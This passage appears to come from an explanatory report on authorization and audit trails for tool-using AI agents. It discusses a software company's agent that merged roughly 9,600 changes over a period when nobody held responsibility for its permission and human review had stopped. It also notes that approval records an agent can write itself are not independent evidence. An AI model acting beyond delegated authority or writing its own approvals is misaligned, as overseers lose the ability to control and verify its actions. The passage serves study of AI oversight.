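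The record can't prove that the agent obeyed it, so the auditor also needs the log. The agent also mustn't be able to write the director's approval because, as Manji points out, a decision record that the agent can write isn't independent evidence. No auditor had examined Bashi AI's evidence when Manji wrote the paper, so it is unclear how much weight a real auditor would give a record like Marta's.

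In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue that every consequential action by an agent should be traceable to a person, limited to what that person delegated and open to challenge afterward. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements. The dental software company can trace the permission to its technical director and show that the server enforced its limits, but it can't show that anyone would have answered a challenge before January 2030.

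The auditor also asks who was responsible for the permission between November 2028 and January 2030. Nobody was, and the Friday reading had stopped. At 160 merges a week, the agent merged about 9,600 changes in that time.
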